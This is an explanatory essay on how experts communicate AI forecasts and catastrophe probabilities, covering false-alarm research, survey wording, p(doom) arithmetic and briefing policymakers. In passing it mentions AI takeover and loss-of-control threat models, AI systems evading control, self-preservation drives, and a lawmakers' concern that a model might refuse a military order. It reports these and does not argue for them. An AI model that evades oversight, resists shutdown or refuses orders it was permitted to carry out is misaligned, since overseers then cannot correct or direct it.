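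Some people in the field worried from the beginning that the audience might not remember. In 2023, soon after the heads of AI companies began signing public statements about extinction, one specialist warned on a forum that the campaign might have succeeded too early. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. By 2028, he wrote, the alarm of 2023 might look silly just as the danger was becoming acute, and politicians who had risked their reputations on it would be hard to persuade again. He advised colleagues to say clearly that nobody knew the date and that it might well be decades off. One reader replied that few people would think the warnings foolish, because AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime. The specialist called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader was less sure, because people who enjoy a technology for years without harm may conclude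 that it is harmless. The attention that followed the incidents of summer 2026 supports the first reader's view so far.

### What research on false alarms has found

Weather forecasters have studied for longer whether false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places that had recently had a higher share of false alarms, after allowing for factors such as the strength of the storm. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. This suggests that some people had stopped taking cover, though casualty records can't show what people were thinking.

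Survey results have been different. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). People's beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than deaths, but the result shows that many people don't track how often warnings are false.

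The most useful study for a speaker is Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads, with a large penalty if the roads froze untreated. A computer advised them but sometimes gave false alarms. People followed the advice less when it had often been wrong, but moderate reductions in false alarms made little difference. Giving people the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than those reductions did.

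A resident of Oklahoma may hear dozens of tornado warnings and learn within the hour whether each was right, whereas someone who hears an AI forecast waits years and may never agree with others about whether the milestone has been reached. Responding to a tornado warning also means spending only twenty minutes in a basement, which is less than what most AI specialists want from governments. Despite these differences, the experiment on salting is a reason to include the probability with the warning, since people who know that the chance is 25% have less reason to feel cheated when nothing happens.

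### Forecasts that were too early and too late

Some confident predictions about AI did set dates that were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

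Recent forecasts of measurable AI progress mostly underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with results. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done quite well.

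The largest error concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd expected faster progress than most, but he gave only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September.

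The sceptics were right about some things. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. Solving well-defined problems is also easier to measure than doing a whole job. But dismissive forecasts can fail too, and people notice those failures less than they notice failed alarming ones. When 2027 ends, far more people will remember that a scenario had that year in its title than that typical AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics were off by 28 years. A sceptic who tells the public that something won't happen for decades should state a probability and a date, and should expect to answer for them.

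### Revising a forecast in public

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive need to change with the evidence, and unless forecasters announce the changes, the public is left with the old dates. Patel announced such a change better than most in his essay of 13 November 2026. He wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away, and that he now expected AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. One reason was that AI had gone from failing school mathematics competitions to solving famous problems in about two years, and he thought AI research resembled the kind of mathematics at which AI does best. He also cited METR's finding, after three months inside Anthropic, that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Eleven days later he answered his critics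 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), starting with a reader who asked whether he used AI in a real job.

Patel recalled his old view from memory and gave no probability for either that view or his new one. Ord quotes an earlier forecast of Patel's, with a median of 2032, but it was for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work. That is a different milestone from beating every expert in every field, so nobody can work out from the essay exactly how far Patel's view has moved.

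A dated record would fix the first gap. The speaker writes down each forecast on the day they make it, keeps the old ones visible and puts each correction in the same place as the original. The AI Futures Project keeps a table like this. Lifland writes beside two of his own entries that he has forgotten why he changed his mind, which shows why memory isn't enough.

Giving the reason for a changed forecast lets readers judge whether the speaker is responding to evidence or to fashion. The reason is most convincing when the speaker named the evidence in advance. Ryan Greenblatt had described what very fast progress in 2025 might look like, including AI that could complete eight-hour programming tasks with a 50% success rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), he reported that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but much slower than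 in that scenario.

The milestone, the statistic and any conditions must stay the same. If a better definition of the milestone comes along, the speaker can forecast under both the old and new definitions for a while. Moving from "AI that beats every expert" to "AI that does most office work" just as the deadline passes will look like an excuse, even when the new definition is an improvement.

These rules also help when a forecast changes only because time has passed without arrival. When 2028 ends without arrival, the forecaster in the first example has to scale the remaining 75% up to 100%. The chance of arrival in 2029 rises from 12% to 16% (0.12 ÷ 0.75), but the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 falls from 55% to 40%, and the median moves beyond 2031. A newspaper might report that the forecaster had pushed back the date again, although the forecaster had learned only that two years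 had passed without arrival.

In January 2029 the forecaster might therefore write: "In December 2026 I gave a 25% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually every intellectual task by the end of 2028. It hasn't. I now think there's a 40% chance that it will by the end of 2031, down from 55%. The estimate fell only because two of the five years have passed without it happening."

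## Saying how likely and how severe a catastrophe is

People who ask a specialist what will happen after advanced AI arrives usually get a p(doom), an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and compare it with the last one they heard. The two figures often aren't comparable because they describe different events, cover different periods or depend on different conditions.

### One name for several questions

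In September 2026, Evan Hubinger said there is more than a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. His statement is clearer than most because it specifies an event and a period. But CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes the word "could", and a literal-minded reader might take the 10% as the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone.

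Other well-known estimates are vaguer about the outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for measures to avoid extinction, but neither of the two estimates it quotes mentions extinction. Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei gave 10–25% that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In an interview by Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, David Krueger calls extinction "more likely than not", but only if governments don't change course. Geoffrey Hinton's latest estimate comes from an October interview with the *Guardian*, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

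| Speaker | Event | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Hinton | Human extinction | Coming decades | None stated | 10–20% |
| Bengio | A catastrophic outcome | None stated | None stated | 20% |
| Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None stated | None stated | 10–25% |
| Krueger | Human extinction | None stated | Governments don't change course | Over 50% |

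Bengio's estimate in the last column is higher than Hubinger's, but Hubinger's is for a narrower event and a shorter period, so he may well be the more worried of the two.

Journalists often report a different event from the one their source described. Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, has "human extinction" in its title but quotes Paul Christiano on a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people could survive. Journalists also combine different people's claims. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread mentioned the end of the decade but gave no probability. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's 10% with Coxon's name and date, although the article itself attributes the figure correctly. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be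 only about 4% by the end of 2030.

### From a conditional figure to an overall one

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2040. She also thinks that, if somebody does, there is a 25% chance of a catastrophe in which people permanently lose control of their future. The 25% is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another happens. Her overall chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence built by 2040 is

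0.40 × 0.25 = 10%.

If she expects everyone to die in half of those catastrophes, her probability of extinction is 5%. She could honestly give 25%, 10% or 5% as her p(doom), and a critic who found all three in different interviews could accuse her of changing her story.

Her 10% also leaves out catastrophes caused by AI that falls short of superintelligence. If she sees a 2% chance of an equally permanent catastrophe in the 60% of futures where nobody builds superintelligence by 2040, her total rises to 11.2% (0.10 + 0.60 × 0.02). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) breaks down the risk in a similar way but in more detail. It separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human agency follows. It also allows for people losing their agency gradually, without any single disaster. This arithmetic keeps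 a speaker's figures consistent with one another, but it doesn't show whether the 25% was right.

These figures can differ widely. One prominent safety researcher wrote on a forum in 2026 that he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that human extinction would follow a takeover about a quarter of the time, which implies roughly a 9% chance of extinction. A reporter describing his view could print either number.

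### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In 2022 it contacted authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them, about 17%, responded. The 2023 survey, which also produced the dates of 2047 and 2116, went to authors from six leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a response rate of 15% for that survey.

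AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period in the question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
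| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are so much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. The answers also varied widely. On the first question in 2023, the middle half spanned 19 percentage points.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. The median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the general category includes loss of control and so must be at least as likely. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result is a good reason not to treat either median as precise.

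Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. People who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people already worried about AI can't have produced that figure alone. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind.

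In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind such figures. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with statements rather than giving probabilities. Most (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think we can always turn it off, while people who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

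The less concerned people also knew less about AI safety research, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of their scepticism. The evidence for this is weak. Participants who knew the idea of instrumental convergence (that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on) were more likely to reject the claim that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who are already worried may also read more about safety. Field also had participants read a short passage, usually a warning about advanced technology, and their views barely changed.

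A newer panel defined catastrophe differently again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. Over three rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. Assuming companies and governments carried on as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the figure was 21.5%. But "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause financial losses that large. The 21.5% is therefore not comparable to a p(doom) that refers to human extinction.

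The 24 figures can't be added together either. Even with practical safety measures, the experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would exceed 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%. But they clearly aren't independent, since an AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon fits two of the categories. The overall chance based on these figures could therefore be far lower.

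### How "half of AI researchers" entered the debate

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported the first results of that year's survey in August. The median answer to the question about failing to control AI was 10%, so half of the 162 people who answered it gave at least that figure. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* that over 700 researchers had taken part in a survey and that half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. They asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half its engineers say it has a 10% chance of crashing. As others repeated the claim, it became "half of AI researchers think there's a 10% chance that AI will kill us all".

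By then the claim left out most of what a listener would need to judge it. More than four in five of the researchers AI Impacts contacted had not responded. Only 162 of those who did had answered that question, and the median answer to the other version was 5%. The claim no longer included the word "disempowerment", and the question had never set a time limit. The aeroplane comparison was also misleading, because engineers can check their estimates against test flights and crash records.

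Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* points out that 110 respondents, or 20%, gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance. Using that result for the headline "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" would be just as misleading as the claim about a 10% risk.

The critics were right about the omissions, but other survey results supported the number. In 2022, 48% of the people who answered a separate question gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. When 661 people answered the question about control in 2023, the median was again 10%. A fair version would be: "In a 2023 survey that 15% of the invited AI researchers answered, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction."

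People who want to play down the risk misreport surveys too. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) took its headline from a University College London survey. The survey asked an open-ended question, and someone who doesn't mention extinction unprompted may still give it a 5% chance. The article also says that only 21% of the experts in Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence. Field's abstract says this too, but according to the results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well.

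### Where the figures of September 2026 stand

In 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at any time in the future at 5%. That researcher's figure for extinction alone within ten years can't be above 5% and is probably well below it. Hubinger is therefore much more worried than the median researcher was, although the common "10%" makes him sound close to the middle of the surveys.

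He is less unusual among people who work on the problem. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most people in such a group already thought the danger was serious. A commenter on the forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compared citing similar surveys to polling philosophers of religion to find out whether philosophers believe in God. A 2022 forecasting tournament produced much lower estimates, with a median for extinction from AI this century of about 3% among AI specialists and about 0.4% among superforecasters.

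Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September that 10% did not seem an unreasonable estimate, that nobody really knew how to make one, and that saying 1% would be silly. The source for this is 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), which also attributes Hubinger's figure to Coxon. Hinton's October range of 10–20% covers a longer period, so it doesn't necessarily mean that he had become more pessimistic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%. A host who introduces Hinton with one of these numbers should say when he gave it and what it refers to.

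### "Nobody knows, so it will be fine"

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead and that we should go ahead with it anyway. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that this was what he called the safe uncertainty fallacy, reasoning from "the situation is completely uncertain" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a vast alien starship approaching Earth, he wrote, nobody would take their uncertainty about what was going to happen as a sign that we were safe.

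Cowen's case was better than that summary suggests, because he gave reasons for optimism that people can debate. He thought that earlier transformative technologies had done more good than harm, and that other countries, including China, would keep developing AI if America stopped. Alexander's objection applies to anyone who offers no such reasons and treats ignorance itself as reassuring.

Ignorance doesn't justify a high figure either, because the figure it produces depends on how one lists the possibilities. Alexander suggested that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. If the only two possibilities listed are that AI kills everyone or that it doesn't, extinction gets 50%. If the list is that everyone dies, people survive without power, life goes on much as before, or life gets far better, extinction gets 25%. A speaker needs an argument about AI to put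 the risk at 50%, just as they would to put it at 1%.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

The opposite mistake is to present a guess as if it were a measurement. In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Estimates of extinction from AI have no such data or theory behind them, and the two considered them little more than feelings expressed as numbers. A forecaster's good record on elections or wars doesn't do much to show that their extinction estimates are accurate, because scoring adds almost no penalty for saying 1% when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that a government shouldn't restrict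 people's freedom based on estimates that many reasonable people reject.

One experiment supports them. Researchers gave members of the public examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction from AI as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had simply given a percentage. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen this effect only once. A respondent who meant one in a million would also be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%.

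Repetition can make a number look better established than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models from 33 developers typically answered about 10% when given the AI Impacts question. The paper warns that these aren't independent judgements, since the models are probably repeating published polls and other text they were trained on. People who say 10% may also be partly repeating one another.

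Grace's main reply to the charge that the estimates are unreliable is that every policy depends on some guess about the future. A government that leaves AI unregulated is acting as if the risk were low, even if nobody writes down a figure. The surveys also disproved the once common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both points, because they favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. If a safety test is worth its cost whether the risk is 1% or 30%, a legislator can vote for it without deciding which estimate is right. The estimates are good enough to show that a risk deserves investigation, but far too rough to calculate how many billions to spend on it.

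Hinton had much the same dispute with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI. Huang said in September 2026 that Hinton's figure had no basis in science or research, and that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist says it. As 凤凰网 reports, Hinton answered that he was trying to convey a real chance of something extremely serious, not to make a prediction, and added that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. Huang has a large financial interest in the matter, but he was right that the figure isn't a measurement. Hinton's answer is also a little too convenient, since he keeps giving the 10% figure and people quote it as an estimate. His remark about 1% suggests a better answer. Someone who says 1% is claiming to be 99% sure that humanity will survive AI, and Hinton could say that nobody has the evidence for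 that much confidence.

### The appeal to tiny chances

Some speakers try to avoid arguing about how likely extinction is by saying that even a tiny chance of it would be worth almost any effort to prevent. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. The total is much larger if future generations count. Nick Bostrom has used 10^16 as a cautious estimate of how many people could yet live on Earth, and a millionth of that is 10 billion.

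Evidence hardly affects this argument, because even if the risk were shown to be a thousand times smaller, the average loss would still be 10 million lives. The argument can also support the opposite policy, since there is some tiny chance that halting AI would leave humanity without a defence against a future plague. Yudkowsky named the general problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that the possibility of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. In the mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises so much in return that handing it over seems worthwhile even if there is only a minuscule chance he is honest.

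Worried specialists such as Soares reject the argument that even a tiny chance of catastrophe justifies action, because it misstates their view. Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor reject it because it could justify almost any restriction. It also gives a public audience the impression that the speaker has no evidence of a larger risk.

A small chance of catastrophe can justify a proportionate response when there are reasons behind the estimate. In February 2025, NASA briefly put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at 3.1%. Astronomers observed it further, in proportion to the risk, and stopped worrying when the new observations all but ruled out an impact within days. A specialist who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, and can explain why it isn't 0.001%, can ask for the same kind of response.

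### Mueller's list of failed alarms

*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, by the political scientist Mueller (2026), places the current warnings about AI in a long line of mistaken ones. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Later warnings were about Japan, China and terrorism. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds pollution, overpopulation and global warming to the list.

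Such a list can't include an alarm that was right about the end of humanity, because nobody would be here to write it down. Even without that problem, a short list proves little. Laplace's rule of succession is a crude formula for estimating a probability from a record. If something has never happened in n cases, the estimated chance that it happens next time is 1 ÷ (n + 2). After ten failed alarms, that is 1 in 12, or about 8%. It would take 98 failures to bring the estimate down to 1%. The rule assumes that all the alarms are alike and that every probability was equally plausible at the start, so the 8% isn't a serious estimate for AI. But concluding from Mueller's list that the risk is "negligible" requires a further argument.

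Some of the alarms may also have been reasonable. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would still have had a 45% chance of avoiding one for 80 years. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dismisses AI doom as imaginary but grants that nuclear war posed an existential threat and that countries reduced it by dismantling weapons. Mueller quotes with approval a newspaper editorial saying that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", but people rarely decide to restrain something that nobody has warned them about.

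Mueller writes that if we are still here in ten years, AI alarmists will be able to announce that they were "90 percent right". He has a point, since ten years of survival would be even weaker evidence against a 10% forecast than a missed date is against a 25% one. Forecasters can make the claim easier to test by naming earlier events we should expect if the danger is real, such as AI systems evading control more often as they improve. Mueller also thinks Morgenthau lost credibility over time by saying that nothing could be done, which is a useful caution for anyone giving a warning.

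### Sentences for 1%, 10% and 50%

A speaker at 1% has to avoid both dismissing the risk and borrowing the argument from tiny chances. Stating a separate figure for a lesser disaster helps, because many people at 1% for extinction are much more worried about something smaller:

"I think AI probably won't wipe us out. I'd put the chance at about one in a hundred this century, because I expect problems to show up while they're still small enough to fix. I'm more worried about an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people, which I'd put at one in ten. Both are rough judgements, but high enough that I want independent safety tests."

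The researcher at 10% in the earlier example can give her overall figure and then say how much of it is extinction:

"I think there's about a one in ten chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2040 and people permanently lose control of their future as a result. I'd expect everyone to die in about half of those cases, so I put the chance of extinction at one in twenty. Nobody can measure this, and other researchers' estimates range from almost zero to almost certain."

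If she has time for only one number and the question was about extinction, it should be one in twenty.

A speaker at 50% should say plainly that this is well above what most AI researchers have said, and what it depends on. In 2023 only about one in ten of those surveyed put even a 25% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction. The speaker also has to make clear that "fifty-fifty" is an estimate and doesn't mean "I have no idea":

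"If companies keep racing, I think it's about as likely as not that AI kills everyone within thirty years. Most AI researchers would give a much lower probability. Mine is high because I expect AI to become far more capable than we are before anyone learns to control it. If governments agreed to stop the race, I'd put the risk below one in ten."

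## Briefing policymakers when experts disagree

A legislator who hears that the chance of catastrophe is one in ten may have to vote on something that week, whereas a television viewer mostly has to decide how worried to be. The legislator needs to know which decision the estimate affects, how high the risk must be for a measure to do more good than harm, and who bears the consequences if the decision is wrong.

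Suppose a measure costs C, the disaster it guards against would cost L, and the measure would prevent a share r of such disasters. On average it pays for itself if the probability of the disaster is higher than

C ÷ (r × L).

For example, a programme of compulsory testing might cost $1 billion and halve the chance of an AI-assisted attack that would do $200 billion of damage. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of an attack without it is above 1 ÷ (0.5 × 200), or 1%. If one expert puts that chance at 3% and another at 30%, both should support the programme. If it cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 10% and only the second expert should support it. An adviser who works out the threshold first can spend the meeting on the disagreements that would change the decision.

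The formula doesn't show who bears the losses. Developers and their customers will have paid for any tests that prove unnecessary, and victims will bear the harm if the committee rejects the tests and an attack follows. Elected officials answer to both groups. The formula is also of little use for extinction, because there is no agreed figure for L.

Officials also have their own questions. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that members of a congressional subcommittee who met in April raised federal workers' use of chatbots with sensitive data, AI-generated pornography of real people, and the possibility that a model might refuse a military order on moral grounds. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October the British government was still struggling to agree which risks its rules should address.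 A speaker who wants to discuss loss of control should expect to answer these questions too, and should propose a decision that the listener has the power to make. For example, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) suggests that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards, while warning that it needs the United States and China on board. A British minister can act on that suggestion, but a speaker briefing a state legislator in Ohio would need a different one.

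### The honest broker and the advocate

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. compared expert advisers to people helping a visitor find somewhere to eat. An advocate recommends one restaurant, while an honest broker describes all the places in town and lets the visitor choose. Pielke thought a democracy needs both advocates, who try to narrow a policy choice to one option, and honest brokers, who set out the options and what is likely to follow from each.

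Roger Pielke Jr. objected to what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which experts present themselves as neutral while steering the listener towards one choice. Suppose an adviser privately wants a ban on superintelligence. She tells a committee that its options are to do nothing, accept the companies' promises or pass a ban. She describes each option accurately but leaves out compulsory testing and legal liability. The committee may choose the ban believing it has considered every option. When a later witness mentions the missing ones, members will wonder what else she left out and may stop believing the facts she got right. Her opponents will also start attacking the science, because she used it to hide her politics.

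Schneier on Security made a similar complaint in an essay about the AI debate, whose factions often promote their views "without acknowledging alternatives" (Schneier on Security, 2023). ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs legislators in several countries, is at least open about its aim. It states on its American page that it wants a global prohibition on developing superintelligent AI. It also calls itself "strictly non-partisan" there, and a group that favours no party can still advocate a particular policy option, which an honest broker would not do.

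Experts may fear that admitting to a preference will make them less credible. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by a fictional climate scientist, who either just reported a finding or went further, in some versions urging a particular policy. Participants found him about as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he only reported the finding, except when he recommended building nuclear power plants. The participants were members of the public rather than legislators, but the results suggest that openly taking a position often harms credibility less than experts expect.

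Nobody can be a perfectly honest broker, because deciding which options are realistic already involves a judgement about values. Pielke thought a committee whose members disagree could fill that role better than one person. A specialist who has to brief alone can say which option she prefers and explain why equally well-informed people prefer another.

### Two statements and a long report

Experts have tried several ways of telling governments what they jointly believe. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no probability, date or remedy, so people who put the risk at 1% and at 90% could both sign it, as could supporters of more research and supporters of a ban. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the *New York Times* that a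 long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

Hundreds of scientists and other public figures signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After that, nobody could plausibly tell a minister that only cranks worried about extinction. But the statement didn't help a minister choose between two bills, and its wording was easy to exaggerate. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* carries the headline "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The signatories had said that both risks should be priorities, which doesn't imply they are equally large.

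The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, added a demand for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It did not specify who would decide when there was a consensus. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. The company heads who had signed in 2023 were not among the first signatories, though at least one of them, Amodei, still describes the risks as serious but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". An official who compares the two lists of signatories can therefore see roughly where people who agree about the danger begin to disagree about the remedy.

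The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people might manage them, but recommends no policies. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

Bengio and colleagues mostly express confidence through wording rather than a fixed scale like the IPCC's. They state flatly that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, but call it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. They report that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. This wording separates observations from expectations, which helps an official who has to defend a decision later. But "some experts" could mean a tenth of the field or half of it. A yearly report also goes out of date quickly.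 This one described the AI systems of early 2026 as lacking the abilities needed for a loss of control, and any update would have to include the break-ins of the following summer.

The report's most useful idea for policymakers is the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but good evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation favours inaction, partly because companies control much of the evidence. It recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document models and report incidents. Such rules partly resolve the dilemma because they impose relatively little burden if the danger turns out to be small.

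### How people respond to agreement and disagreement

Researchers have tested messages about expert consensus most thoroughly on climate change. For *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2024), Bojana Većkalov and colleagues surveyed 10,527 people and told some of them that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This corrected their estimates of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation. It raised belief in climate change and worry about it by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and had no detectable direct effect on support for public action.

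A consensus message is therefore a good way to inform people of what experts think, but on its own it does little to change what they want governments to do. AI specialists also don't agree on the probability of extinction the way 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming. They could truthfully use a consensus message only for a weaker claim, such as that many researchers consider the risk worth taking seriously.

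In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler showed all participants how many members of an expert panel took each side of an issue, and gave some of them a comment from one expert on each side as well. Even though they had seen the count, those who read the comments were worse at telling issues on which the panel largely agreed from issues on which it was split. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy.

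Legislative hearings often have the same format as Koehler's experiment, with one witness for each side. If the chair opens by reading out a survey, members may forget it once the witnesses start arguing. The staff who choose the witnesses can do more, for instance by inviting two who hold the common view and one who dissents.

### False balance and false consensus

False balance means presenting two views as equally supported among experts when they are not. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff documented it in *Balance as Bias* (2004), a study of climate change coverage in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation explains it, although scientists had largely settled the question.

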